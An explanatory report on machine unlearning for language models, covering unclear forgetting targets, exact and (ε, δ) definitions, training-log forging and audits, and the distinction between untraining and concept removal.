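# What machine unlearning optimises: unclear forgetting targets and the dispute over what counts as unlearning

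## What is machine unlearning, and when is a forgetting objective ill-posed?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer retains a particular piece of data, fact, concept or ability. Training a new large model without the unwanted material costs too much to repeat for every removal request, so researchers look for ways to alter the existing model. They call nearly all of these attempts unlearning, but disagree about whether all of them qualify.

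A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To train it, developers run it over an enormous collection of text and keep nudging the weights so that the tokens that really came next would have been a little more probable. The probability that the finished model gives to a whole passage z, made of tokens z₁ to zₙ, after an opening x is the product of the single steps:

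p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × p(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, use this quantity to decide whether a model can reproduce a song or a book. They take 100 characters of the work as the opening and count the next 100 as extractable if the model gives them a probability of at least 0.001. Since 100 characters come to about 25 tokens, reaching that threshold requires a geometric average probability of roughly 0.76 per correct token.

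Training of this kind leaves no entry that someone could look up and delete. Each update changes many weights, and each weight contributes to outputs on unrelated subjects. The text from which a model learns a fact is also scattered across its training data. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Ken Liu, 2024) gives the example of Joe Biden's presidency, which appears in news articles, books and casual messages. Jha and colleagues found text matching the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of a single training corpus. Besides lyrics sites, they found the words in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a food review about a sandwich.

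### From deleted records to forgotten ideas

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, by Cao and Yang, proposed systems that could forget a piece of data and everything computed from it. Cao and Yang wanted to let users remove their private data, to clear out false records that an attacker had slipped into a malware detector's training data, and to correct recommendations spoiled by wrong entries, such as those left by someone who had borrowed the user's laptop.

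Their systems were small by present standards, and the solution was exact. One of the malware detectors used ratios of counts, such as N_F/N, the share of malicious training samples that contain a given feature. To forget one malicious sample with that feature, the system subtracts it from both counts, which gives (N_F − 1)/(N − 1), the same number that retraining without the sample would have produced. The subtraction took under a second, while retraining took more than a day. The meaning of "forgetting" was clear in this case because the request was to remove a specific record, and the subtraction removed it from the counts.

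Much of the work that followed concerned personal data, under pressure from the European right to erasure, and it settled the basic vocabulary. The original model is the model before unlearning. The forget set is the collection of concrete examples given to the unlearning algorithm. The retain set is classically the rest of the training data, but for language models it is usually a sample that represents what the model should keep. Researchers compare the result with a reference model, ideally the retrained model, which is trained from scratch by the same procedure without the forget set. The influence of the forget set is the difference that its presence in training made. Removal takes the influence or the information out of the model itself, while suppression stops the model, or the system around it, from showing the information, whether or not it remains inside.

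Language models then brought a different kind of request. In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich tried to stop a model from producing Harry Potter content. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as covering such content wherever the model had picked it up, whether from the novels or from blog posts and news articles about them. In 2024, the WMDP benchmark made hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity the target for forgetting, and *RWKU* (Jin and colleagues) used 200 famous people. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) also lists artistic styles, toxic language and backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model). Most of these requests name an idea without supplying the records that go with it. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, who approach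 the subject from ethics and epistemology, argue that it is unclear whether the field's technical methods match its ethical goals.

### From "forget Stephen King" to "it forgot Stephen King"

Several steps lead from a request to a claim that a model has forgotten something. Someone turns the request into a forget set. Developers then update the model using a loss, which is a formula that scores how far the model is from what they want. A test scores the updated model, and someone uses that score to claim that the model forgot X. Each step requires a decision that the request does not contain, as a request to forget the novelist Stephen King shows.

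The scope of the request is unclear. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that it could mean the facts of King's life, his works, quotations from them, or discussion of derived works such as film adaptations. It is also unclear which system must forget. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, treat this as a separate question because a model may be part of an application that also has a document store and a memory. For example, a chatbot that searches the web can still fetch King's biography after its model has forgotten it.

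Somebody must then choose which texts go in the forget set and which go in the retain set. King's encyclopedia entry, the full text of his novels and forum threads about them are three different forget sets, and an algorithm that trains on one may leave most of what the model learned from the others intact. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a set containing only some examples of a behaviour does not uniquely specify that behaviour. Some material, such as Stanley Kubrick's film of *The Shining*, could go in either the forget set or the retain set.

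With both sets in hand, the developer needs a loss. Xu and colleagues give the general shape that most methods share, here in slightly simplified notation:

J(θ) = λ_f · L_f(θ) + λ_r · L_r(θ) + γ · Ω(θ, θ₀)

Here, θ is the weights of the changed model and θ₀ is the weights of the original. L_f measures how much of the forget target is left, L_r measures errors on the retain set, and Ω penalises distance from the original model. The multipliers λ_f, λ_r and γ determine how much damage elsewhere is acceptable for a given amount of forgetting, a trade-off that a request to forget a novelist doesn't specify.

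A forget set alone does not determine the unlearned model, because different algorithms can produce very different results from the same set. Jha and colleagues tried to stop three models from reproducing 50 works each. They searched a training corpus for matching text and gave identical forget sets to three published algorithms. On average, SimNPO cut the number of extractable passages by 10.5%, RMU by 32.8% and UNDIAL by 98.2%. The algorithms also cut extractable passages from works that nobody had asked the models to forget, by 18.7% for SimNPO, 35.5% for RMU and 83.5% for UNDIAL.

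It is also unclear how the model should behave after unlearning. If asked who wrote *The Green Mile*, it might decline to answer, name another author, or guess as a model never trained on text about King would. Ken Liu raises the same problem with Biden, asking who the model should think he is if not a politician, and concludes that the choice may be up to the practitioner. In principle, retraining the model without the text about King would settle the question, but retraining is expensive, and someone would first have to find every trace of King in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

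The test implies another interpretation of the request, that the model should forget facts about the person. RWKU has 13,131 questions and prompts for its 200 people, about 66 each. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes its fill-in-the-blank items as sentences from the person's Wikipedia page with key facts blanked out. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) reproduces some of the items on King, including one that asks for the title of his memoir about his writing process and another that asks for the collection of novellas that marked his departure from horror. Lower scores on these items count as better forgetting, but a model could fail all of them and still continue a paragraph of one of his novels word for word.

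Announcing that a model "forgot Stephen King" suggests removal, but a low score on a set of questions is just as compatible with suppression. Readers also can't tell from the announcement alone which definition of authorship, which texts, which trade-off and which questions were used.

### When the objective has no single answer

Early in the twentieth century, Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and is stable, meaning that small changes in the problem's data change the solution only slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. This report uses his test to organise the difficulties with forgetting. The framing is not taken from the unlearning literature, and it fits loosely in places because few requests to forget are stated mathematically. A forgetting objective is ill-posed if no model satisfies it, if several models satisfy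 it equally well, or if small changes in the set-up greatly change the resulting model.

No solution exists when the demands contradict each other. The song "Red Terror" by The Weeknd quotes a poem of 1910, as Jha and colleagues note. Suppose that a rights holder wants the song suppressed and that the retain set contains the poem. Wherever a test passage and its opening both fall inside the quoted lines, the same continuation after the same words must have a probability both below 0.001 and at least 0.001. No model can meet both demands, but an optimiser will still return one. Suppose the forgetting loss is the simplest one, the training loss with its sign reversed, and ignore the distance penalty. If p is the probability of the disputed passage, the forget term is λ_f log p and the retain term is −λ_r log p, which sum to (λ_f − λ_r) log p. The developer sees the loss fall whichever multiplier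 is larger, but when λ_f is larger, training pushes p towards 0 and suppresses the poem along with the song, and when λ_r is larger, training pushes p towards 1 and the model keeps the song.

*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) deals with the less extreme case, in which goals conflict without contradicting each other outright, and derives a measure of hardness that a model's owner can check before unlearning. Above a certain threshold, small updates that improve forgetting must worsen performance on the retain set. Because this result covers only small updates, a satisfactory model might still exist further from the current one. Jha and colleagues' experiments also leave this possibility open, although they found no model that forgot selectively. When they built the forget set from the same passages that the test would use, SimNPO and UNDIAL completely suppressed the requested works in all three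 models, but also suppressed between 72% and 100% of the extractable passages from other works.

Uniqueness is the clearest condition mathematically. A model that draws curves of the form y = ax² + bx + c, trained on the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), learns y = x², which fits all three exactly. If the model must then forget the third point, two points remain, and every curve of the form y = ax² + (1 − a)x fits them exactly. These curves include the straight line y = x, which predicts 2 at x = 2, and the original curve, which still predicts the forgotten value of 4. If the objective is only to fit the retained data as well as possible, leaving the model unchanged is therefore an optimal solution.

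*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) makes this point for all models flexible enough to fit their training data exactly. It proposes choosing, from the models that fit the retained data best, the one with the lowest value of some measure of complexity, R. This restores a single answer in the example, but the answer depends on R. Minimising the sum of squared coefficients gives a = ½ and a prediction of 3, while minimising the degree gives the straight line and a prediction of 2. It is less certain how far the argument applies to language models, because a model trained on trillions of tokens does not fit them all exactly. Language models still have a related ambiguity, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data give different models. Cao and Yang allowed for this in 2015 by counting unlearning as complete if the result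 agreed with any one of the possible retrained systems.

The last condition, stability, is at risk whenever the target depends on a few documents. Suppose a private telephone number appears on two web pages in a training corpus. If the forget set contains both pages, the retrained model can produce the number only by luck. If it misses one, the retrained model may still recite the number, provided that one copy was enough to memorise it. A difference of one page among billions can therefore determine whether the model reveals the number, which is what matters to the person who asked for its removal. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026), a statistical treatment, obtains a stable target by assuming that the average loss on the retained data approaches a fixed function as the data grow. That assumption is reasonable for a large sample of similar records, but it gives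 little assurance of stability when the target depends on one or two pages, as with the telephone number.

There is some mixed evidence on how much such changes matter in practice. Jha and colleagues repeated their comparison with forget sets drawn from a different training corpus. Suppression changed little, from 10.5% to 6.8% under SimNPO, from 98.2% to 92.9% under UNDIAL and from 32.8% to 37.4% under RMU. Side effects changed more. Under RMU, the average drop across six tests of general ability rose from 12.7 to 20.5 percentage points. Suppression differs far more between algorithms than between forget sets, but replacing the algorithm is hardly a small change in Hadamard's sense. The instability in these experiments therefore appears mainly in the model's loss of other abilities.

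## What does "as if never trained on it" define, and what does it leave open?

The retrained model is the most definite target that researchers have proposed for a changed model, and Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim at it. Someone must still decide which texts to forget, and whether those texts stand for a wider concept. After that, the right response to a user who asks who wrote *The Green Mile* is whatever the retrained model would give, so developers don't have to choose one.

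### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let D be the training data and S the forget set, so that D∖S (D without S) is the retain set. A is the training procedure with all its settings. A(D) is then the original model and A(D∖S) the retrained model. U is the unlearning algorithm, which takes the original model, the forget set and the training data and returns a changed model, U(A(D), S, D). Unlearning is exact if, for every D and every S inside it,

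U(A(D), S, D) has the same probability distribution as A(D∖S).

Training runs differ by chance, in their random starting weights and in the order of the data. If the definition required equality with one particular retrained model, a second retraining would fail the test. The definition therefore compares the distribution of models that retraining might produce with the distribution of models that the unlearning algorithm might produce.

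Cao and Yang's 2015 rule was looser because it required only a match with any possible retrained system. Suppose retraining produces model P or model Q with equal probability, whichever record is missing. An algorithm that returns P after deleting Alice's record and Q after deleting Bob's satisfies this rule, but anyone who sees the result can tell whose record was deleted. An exact algorithm must return P half the time in both cases, so its output doesn't reveal whose record was deleted.

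Exact unlearning does not always require retraining everything. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes SISA, a method in which developers split the data into shards, train a network on each and combine the networks' predictions. To forget one record, they retrain only the network whose shard contained it. With ten equal shards, this takes about a tenth of the computation of a full training run, but forgetting records scattered across all ten takes as much as the full run.

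Because even this can be too expensive, most researchers settle for approximate unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues give a version by Neel and colleagues, who borrowed its form from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's data can affect a result. An algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if both of these inequalities hold for every D, every S and every set T of possible models:

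Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ T] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ T] + δ

Pr is a probability over the random choices in training and unlearning, ∈ means "belongs to", and e ≈ 2.718. T can be any collection of models, for instance all those that would reveal a certain telephone number. The number ε (epsilon) is zero or more and limits the ratio between the two probabilities, while δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning.

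Suppose 2% of retrained models would reveal the telephone number. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, between about 1.7% and 2.3% of unlearned models may reveal it. With ε = 5, the permitted ratio between the two probabilities is about 148, so an algorithm could pass even if 99% of its models revealed the number. A claim of approximate unlearning therefore means little without the values of ε and δ.

Both inequalities are necessary. The first, with the unlearning algorithm on the left, limits how often an unlearned model may know things that a retrained model would not. The second, with the retrained model on the left, prevents excessive forgetting. If 60% of retrained models know a fact and no unlearned model does, the second inequality becomes 0.6 ≤ δ, which fails for any reasonable δ.

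### How much of an answer came from the forget set?

Feldman's memorisation score, from 2020, puts a number on the contribution of a single example. For an example with input xᵢ and target yᵢ, Triantafillou and colleagues give it as

mem(A, D, i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for f from A(D)] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for f from A(D∖{xᵢ})]

Here f is a trained model. The score is the probability that a model gives the target answer if it trained on the example, minus the probability if it did not. Their illustration is a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A model trained on the picture may well answer "chair", but a model that was not would hardly ever do so, so the picture has a high score.

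For a language model, the same subtraction works with the probability the model assigns to an answer. For example, the forget set might be one magazine interview with an invented novelist, Edda Marlow. The interview gives her birthplace, which several other documents also mention, and is the only document that names the street where she grew up.

| Fact | Original model | Retrained model | Difference made by the interview |
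|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Childhood street | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

After forgetting, the correct probability for the birthplace is 0.60. A model that gives it 0 is wrong by 0.60, twice the error of the original model. For the street, 0 is 0.02 away from the correct value, while the original model is 0.88 away. Reducing both probabilities to zero therefore gives a nearly correct result for the street but makes the birthplace less accurate than before. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that the definition concerns only the additional knowledge the model has because it trained on the forget set. Knowledge that the model would have had anyway should stay.

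The figure of 0.60 is an average over retraining runs. Every retrained model might give the birthplace a probability near 0.60, or six in ten might give it a probability near 1 and the rest a probability near 0. In the second case, an unlearned model that gave 0.60 would be unlike any retrained model. Memorisation scores do not distinguish these cases, but the exact definition does, because it compares whole distributions of models.

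Scores for single examples also can't be added up to predict the effect of deleting several. If a second magazine reprinted the interview, deleting either copy alone might lower the probability of the street from 0.90 to 0.88, giving each copy a score of 0.02, while deleting both might lower it to 0.02. The separate scores add up to a predicted fall of 0.04, but the actual fall would be 0.88. Triantafillou and colleagues take a related measure, cross-influence, from Kulynych and colleagues. It is the effect of including one example on the model's answer to a different one. For instance, the interview might make the model better at completing an encyclopedia's sentence about Marlow's birthplace.

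### When the correct change is no change

If Marlow's publisher asks for the deletion of one copy of the reprinted interview, the correct model is almost identical to the existing one, because the other copies stay in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues make the same point with a drawing of a data set of shapes, where the forget set is two circles and a star. A model retrained without these three still recognises the circles, because many other circles remain, but gets the star wrong.

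For some training procedures, leaving the model unchanged satisfies the definition of unlearning, whichever single example is to be forgotten. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if adding or removing any one example changes the distribution of its models by no more than the two inequalities above allow. Let U be the algorithm that returns the original model unchanged, and let S contain a single example. The condition for unlearning is then the same as the condition for privacy, so if A is private, U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning.

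The drawback is that such a model could never have learned Marlow's street from one interview. If retrained models give the street an average probability of 0.02, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ the original models can average at most about 0.022, so the interview adds almost nothing that would need removing. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, add that meaningful privacy guarantees tend to make models perform poorly. To limit this loss of performance, developers of language models often apply the guarantee only to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller collection. The guarantee then does not cover the much larger body of text used in the first stage of training.

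The guarantee also weakens as the forget set grows. Removing k examples one after another means applying the inequalities k times, which turns ε into kε and δ into δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). For ten documents, with the same starting values, the permitted ratio rises from about 1.1 to 2.7. Jha and colleagues found text from one song in 147 documents. For a forget set of that size, the permitted ratio is about 2.4 million and the additive term is greater than 1, so any algorithm would satisfy the inequalities. The 147 documents may still have had little influence on the model, but the guarantee is no longer evidence of that. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) also finds a connection in the other direction, showing that an algorithm can protect the privacy of deleted records only if it also protects the privacy of the records that remain.

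### Why the weights alone prove nothing

A model can be correctly unlearned without changing, so unchanged weights don't prove that unlearning failed. Thudi and colleagues used this to argue against judging unlearning by the resulting model at all.

Their argument starts from how training proceeds. Developers do not show a model all its data at once. They take a small batch of examples, a minibatch, and compute a gradient for each example, which is a list of numbers giving the direction in which each weight should change. They then update the weights by the average:

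θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b)/b

θₜ is the weights at step t, η is the size of the step, and g₁ to g_b are the gradients of the b examples in the minibatch. The examples affect the weights only through their average. If a model had a single weight, two examples with gradients 3 and −1 would move it exactly as far as two others with gradients 2 and 0.

Real models have many weights, so an exact match is harder to find, but large minibatches make a close one likely. Thudi and colleagues show that the update from a random minibatch of size b differs from the average update by r or more with a probability of at most σ²/(b·r²), where σ² measures how much the updates from single examples vary. This probability shrinks as b grows, so the updates from two large minibatches drawn from the same source will probably both be close to the average, and therefore to each other. They prove that if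 a model's owner can choose the minibatch size and keep collecting data, the probability of finding a match approaches 1 for any margin of error above zero.

Suppose the owner has kept a training log that records the weights after each step and the minibatch that produced them. When someone asks for an example to be removed, the owner replaces each logged minibatch that contains it with another that does not contain it but gives nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The edited log has the same initial and final weights as the original but does not contain the example. Training could therefore have produced the final model with or without the example. Under a definition that requires only that the weights could have come from the retained data, the owner has unlearned the example without changing the model.

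The log does not prove unlearning either. Jia, Thudi and several co-authors had already proposed such logs as a "proof of learning". A verifier picks some steps, recomputes them and checks that the results match the recorded weights within a small margin. The scheme was meant to catch thieves, who have the final model but not the log. An owner who wants to avoid unlearning has the log and needs to fake only the steps in which the unwanted example appeared.

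Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet5, a small network, with MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. To replace a minibatch, they drew many random minibatches that left out the target image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With 1,000 images per minibatch, the distance between the forged and recorded weights was about 10⁻⁶ in 100 trials. Minibatch size had the largest effect on this error, which fell by several orders of magnitude as the size rose to 1,000. Swapping single images to improve the match helped only slightly. When they built the replacements from a fixed set of 1,000 images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. If a check allowed that much error, an owner could claim to have forgotten the other 59,000 images. However, Thudi and colleagues forged only a random sample of single steps in these trials, and they acknowledge that a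 stricter verification scheme might detect their forgeries.

From this they conclude that unlearning is well-defined only at the level of the algorithm. In an audit, an owner can support only the claim that it ran a particular procedure, and outsiders must be able to scrutinise that procedure. They suggest cryptographic or similar methods that let an outsider confirm which data went into a computation. They also suggest controls on where the data came from, because an owner could otherwise run a verifiable computation on forged minibatches.

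### How easy is forging in practice?

Later work has made forging look much harder. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) looked for conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced a given training step. In a talk on the work, Baluta compares this with collision resistance, the cryptographic property that nobody can find two inputs with the same output. The conditions held at every sampled checkpoint, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. Baluta and colleagues trace the disagreement to how forging is defined. Thudi and colleagues counted an update as forged if it was close enough to the original, while Baluta and colleagues required an exact match. They also found that small errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably.

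Whether a verifier can insist on zero error depends on the hardware. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Graphics processors often set that order while running, so an honest owner who repeats a training step may get slightly different weights. Suliman and colleagues measured these honest errors on four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, and compared them with the errors from existing forging methods. At standard precision, the honest errors on the same processor never exceeded 10⁻⁶. When the forger had to replace a whole minibatch, the forged errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the honest ones at standard precision, and about 100 times larger in bfloat16, a coarser number format that speeds up training.

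Forging is easiest when only one example in a large minibatch must be replaced. With one example in 100 and bfloat16 numbers, the best forgeries came within a factor of ten of the honest errors, and some matched them. But the same example could be easy to replace at one point in training and very hard at another, and at standard precision the gap ranged from a factor of ten to nearly 100,000. Suliman and colleagues found that the difficulty increases with the model's loss on the example. When the loss is small, the example barely affects the update, so any other example with a small gradient can replace it. Early in training, the loss is usually large and no good substitute exists. Because the example comes up on every pass through the data, a forger must also replace it at the hard steps.

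These results favour a verifier who knows how much error to expect from honest training, but this can be hard to know. For a LeNet network, repeating a step on the same processor gave errors of about 10⁻⁸, while moving to another type of processor raised them to as much as 10⁻⁶. A verifier who sets the limit at 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest owner with different hardware. Raising it to 10⁻⁶ might also let forgeries through, because Thudi and colleagues reported errors of about that size for theirs, although the experiments differ and the figures are only roughly comparable. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses this problem with a method in which the owner trains at higher precision than necessary, rounds the intermediate results and shares the rounding decisions with the auditor. The method gave exactly the same weights on three types of processor,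 including for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. A zero-error check is therefore possible for a small language model, if the owner cooperates from the start of training and someone pays to repeat the computation.

A forger might invent replacement examples instead of searching the existing data. Suliman and colleagues prove that this cannot work for fully connected networks (in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next) when each minibatch holds a single example, because two different examples never give the same gradient. For larger minibatches, infinitely many exact replacements exist if d·b > d₁·(d + b), where d is the number of input values per example, b is the minibatch size and d₁ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. One demonstration uses 32 images of digits, each with 784 pixels, and 8 hidden units, so the condition holds, with 25,088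 on the left and 6,528 on the right. The condition can hold only if the first hidden layer has fewer units than the minibatch has examples. Even then, the replacement images may contain pixel values that no real image could have, and nobody knows an efficient way to find valid ones. Suliman and colleagues suspect that the search is computationally infeasible but have not proved it.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, ask how much of the space of possible data a forger could use. Under certain smoothness assumptions, the volume of points whose gradient comes within a tolerance t of the original shrinks at least as fast as t^((d−r)/2). Here d is again the number of values per example, and r counts the directions in which changing the example hardly changes the gradient. With t = 0.01 and d − r = 10, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁰, before a constant factor. A forger would therefore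 have to use very unusual data, which an auditor could look for with statistical tests on the claimed minibatches. The bound is better evidence that random draws would fail than that a determined search would. It also seems a poor fit for text collections in which whole passages recur, since a second copy of a passage is a perfect replacement and looks ordinary.

The replies weaken the claim that owners can easily fake a training log. They help much less when an inspector has only the final weights, because all of the checks need the recorded steps. Thudi and colleagues' recommendation still stands, and other researchers have taken it up. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a system designed partly to resist forging. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove that a computation was correct without showing the data.

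### Does a definition over distributions escape the objection?

Forging shows that retraining could have produced a given model, which is much weaker than showing that retraining was likely to produce it. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 original models correctly give Edda Marlow's street when asked, but only one of every 1,000 retrained models does. An owner who keeps the original model may be able to construct a log that leads to that model without including the interview. Doing nothing still has a 90% chance of returning a model that gives the street, compared with 0.1% for retraining. No modest ε and δ would permit that gap, so the (ε, δ) definition rejects doing nothing here, though it accepts it when training was differentially private.

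Thudi and colleagues anticipated this reply. They point out that a forger can also adjust how often each replacement minibatch is drawn. If several sequences of original minibatches lead to the same forged sequence, the forger draws the forged sequence with the sum of the original sequences' probabilities. Training without the example then produces the same distribution of models as training with it, apart from the small errors.

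This answer works only by changing the training procedure, A. The (ε, δ) definition uses the same A on both sides, and a typical A draws its minibatches at random from whatever data it receives. The forger instead picks minibatches to imitate an example that is supposed to be absent. If developers fix A before they know what they will be asked to forget, the forger is comparing the model with the wrong reference. Thudi and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that a definition based on the outputs of training needs constraints on the training process. Their objection therefore defeats definitions that require only that the weights be reachable without the forget set, but it does not make the distributional definition contradictory.

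Their point about auditing still holds, however, because an auditor normally receives only one model, which is a single draw from an unknown distribution. That model can be strong evidence against a claim of forgetting. If nearly all retrained models give the street a probability close to 0.02 and the owner's model gives it 0.90, the owner has probably not removed the interview's influence. A model that gives 0.02 is much weaker evidence for the claim, since the owner might have adjusted only that answer. Checking the inequalities by producing many models and counting outcomes is also impractical, because events as rare as a δ of 10⁻⁶ would take millions of training runs to observe. A guarantee of this kind has to come from a proof about the algorithm, together with evidence that the owner ran it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) also concede in their conference slides, *The Term "Machine Unlearning"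 Is Overused in LLMs*, that nobody can directly check indistinguishability from retraining.

### What the definition leaves to choice

Even with the forget set fixed and every party honest, "as if never trained on it" defines a single target only after several further decisions, including how to measure distance from the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues write the general condition as Dist(unlearned, retrained) ≤ τ, where Dist can be any reasonable measure of the difference between two distributions and τ is the tolerance. The (ε, δ) inequalities are one of several options.

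Different measures can rank the same models differently. The retrained model in the novelist example gives 0.60 to the birthplace and 0.02 to the street. Suppose that one unlearned model gives 0.60 and 0.12, and another gives 0.50 and 0.02. Subtraction scores them equally, since each is off by 0.10 on one fact and right on the other. Ratios score the first as worse, because its figure for the street is too high by a factor of six, while the second's figure for the birthplace is too low by a factor of only 1.2. Someone worried about exposing private details would probably prefer ratios. Georgiev, Park and colleagues call the choice of measure both very important and quite subtle, and propose a measure that compares how strongly unlearned and retrained models favour the right answer.

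Developers must also specify the training procedure, because "the same procedure" can be ambiguous once the data have changed. Suppose the original run made ten passes over a million documents, and the forget set contains 100,000 of them. Ten passes over the remaining documents would mean 10% fewer updates, while keeping the number of updates the same would mean about eleven passes. Developers who tuned their settings on the full data must decide whether to tune them again. They must also decide whether to keep training examples in the retain set if an earlier model trained on the forget set wrote or graded them. Any of these choices fits the definition, which does not require the procedure to be a good one. For example, a procedure that ignored its data would satisfy exact unlearning with no further work, but its models would be useless.

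The definition also leaves open whether to compare the models' parameters or their behaviour. A guarantee about the parameters is stronger because it extends to anything computed from them, including every answer to every prompt. Behaviour is easier to compare, but the result depends on which prompts the tester uses and how the model turns its probabilities into text. For example, the original model might give Marlow's birthplace a probability of 0.90 and the retrained one 0.60. If both models always print their most probable answer, they give the same answer, and a tester would conclude that the interview made no difference to that fact. If they pick answers at random according to their probabilities, the tester would see about 90 correct answers in 100 from the original model and 60 from the retrained one.

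For large language models, the hardest choice is usually what to use in place of the retrained model, since unlearning is meant to avoid the cost of retraining. Without a retrained model, the developer does not know to aim for 0.60, a difficulty that Georgiev and colleagues call the missing targets problem. A single retraining run would not fully solve it. If some retrained models produce the birthplace and others do not, even the average of 100 runs would be uncertain by about five percentage points. In their slides, Yoon and colleagues ask researchers to compare their models with a retrained reference or a clearly stated proxy, but a clearly stated proxy can still be inaccurate. A developer who can afford to retrain only a much smaller model might find that it gives the birthplace a probability of 0.35, because small models learn less from the documents that remain. Aiming for 0.35 would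 push the large model well below the correct value without the developer being able to tell.

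## Does a forget set stand for its own examples or for something larger?

Retraining without the forget set is a suitable reference when a person wants their own records gone. It is less suitable when a developer has a forget set of 500 toxic comments and wants a model that never learned to write such comments, because the training data probably contain many more. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers pursue two different goals under the name of unlearning, each with its own correct result.

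### Untraining and concept removal

Their distinction builds on an older one between training and learning. Training reduces a model's errors on a finite set of examples, whereas learning, in the statistical sense, reduces its expected errors on the whole distribution those examples came from, including examples it has never seen. A model that memorises its examples and does badly on new ones has been trained but has not learned much. Triantafillou and colleagues apply this distinction in reverse. They use "untraining" for undoing the effect of training on the listed examples, and reserve "unlearning" for the more ambitious goal of undoing what the model learned about the wider group those examples represent. Since the rest of the field uses "unlearning" for both, "concept removal" is a less confusing name for the second goal.

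Let S_full be the set of all training examples of some behaviour or concept, and let the forget set S be part or all of it. With the same notation as before, the two goals are:

Untraining: U(A(D), S, D) ≈ A(D∖S)

Concept removal: U(A(D), S, D) ≈ A(D∖S_full)

The sign ≈ means that the two distributions of models are indistinguishable, by a measure that Triantafillou and colleagues do not specify. The algorithm receives the same inputs in both cases, and only the reference model differs.

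In the paper's drawing of shapes, untraining two circles and a star makes the model get only the star wrong. For concept removal, the paper defines the behaviour as "being a circle or a star", and the resulting model gets every circle and star wrong but all other shapes right. The drawing assumes that a model that has never seen a circle will fail on circles, but the definition of concept removal does not require this. If the data also contained ellipses, a model retrained without circles might still recognise circles, and correct concept removal would then leave that ability intact.

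Untraining and concept removal coincide when the forget set contains every training example of the behaviour. They differ most when the forget set holds a few ordinary examples of something common, because untraining then requires almost no change to the model while concept removal requires a large one. They also differ after differentially private training, where untraining a single example requires no change. The model may still have learned the concept well from thousands of examples, and concept removal would have to undo that learning.

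Tests that suit one goal can mislead about the other. A membership inference attack uses a model's responses to infer whether a given text was in its training data. If the attack detects none of the 500 toxic comments, that is evidence of successful untraining. But the model may still write toxic comments because of what it learned from those outside the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that an attack on those other comments could expose this.

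### What a partial forget set leaves open

Developers who want to remove a concept rarely have all of S_full, and Triantafillou and colleagues concede that a part of it can fit several behaviours. Two circles and a star could equally be a sample of circles and stars or of all shapes. Three chapters from Stephen King's novels could represent King's prose or horror fiction in general. Each reading has its own S_full and therefore its own retrained model.

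No algorithm can therefore satisfy the definition for every behaviour that a forget set might represent. Its inputs don't identify which behaviour the requester meant, so it must return the same distribution of models for both readings of the King chapters. Suppose that 90% of models retrained without King's prose can continue another author's ghost story well, but only 10% of models retrained without any horror fiction can. The share of the algorithm's models that can do so will be at least 40 percentage points away from one of these two correct values. No algorithm can close this gap without more information, such as the name of the concept or some examples of horror fiction that the model should keep.

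The ambiguity also affects how researchers judge side effects. Triantafillou and colleagues mention an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a model made to forget the steps for theft could also lose the steps for making a bomb. They interpret this as concept removal, with the theft examples standing for harmful answers in general. A safety team would probably welcome the result, but it would be an error if the request concerned only theft.

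Some abilities have no sensible S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities such as edge detection from their definition, because a vision model may learn to detect edges from many kinds of picture. If every picture contributes, S_full is the whole training set and the reference is an untrained network. Edge detection is a derived capability, meaning a general ability that training on the forget set helped to produce and that extends beyond the examples in that set.

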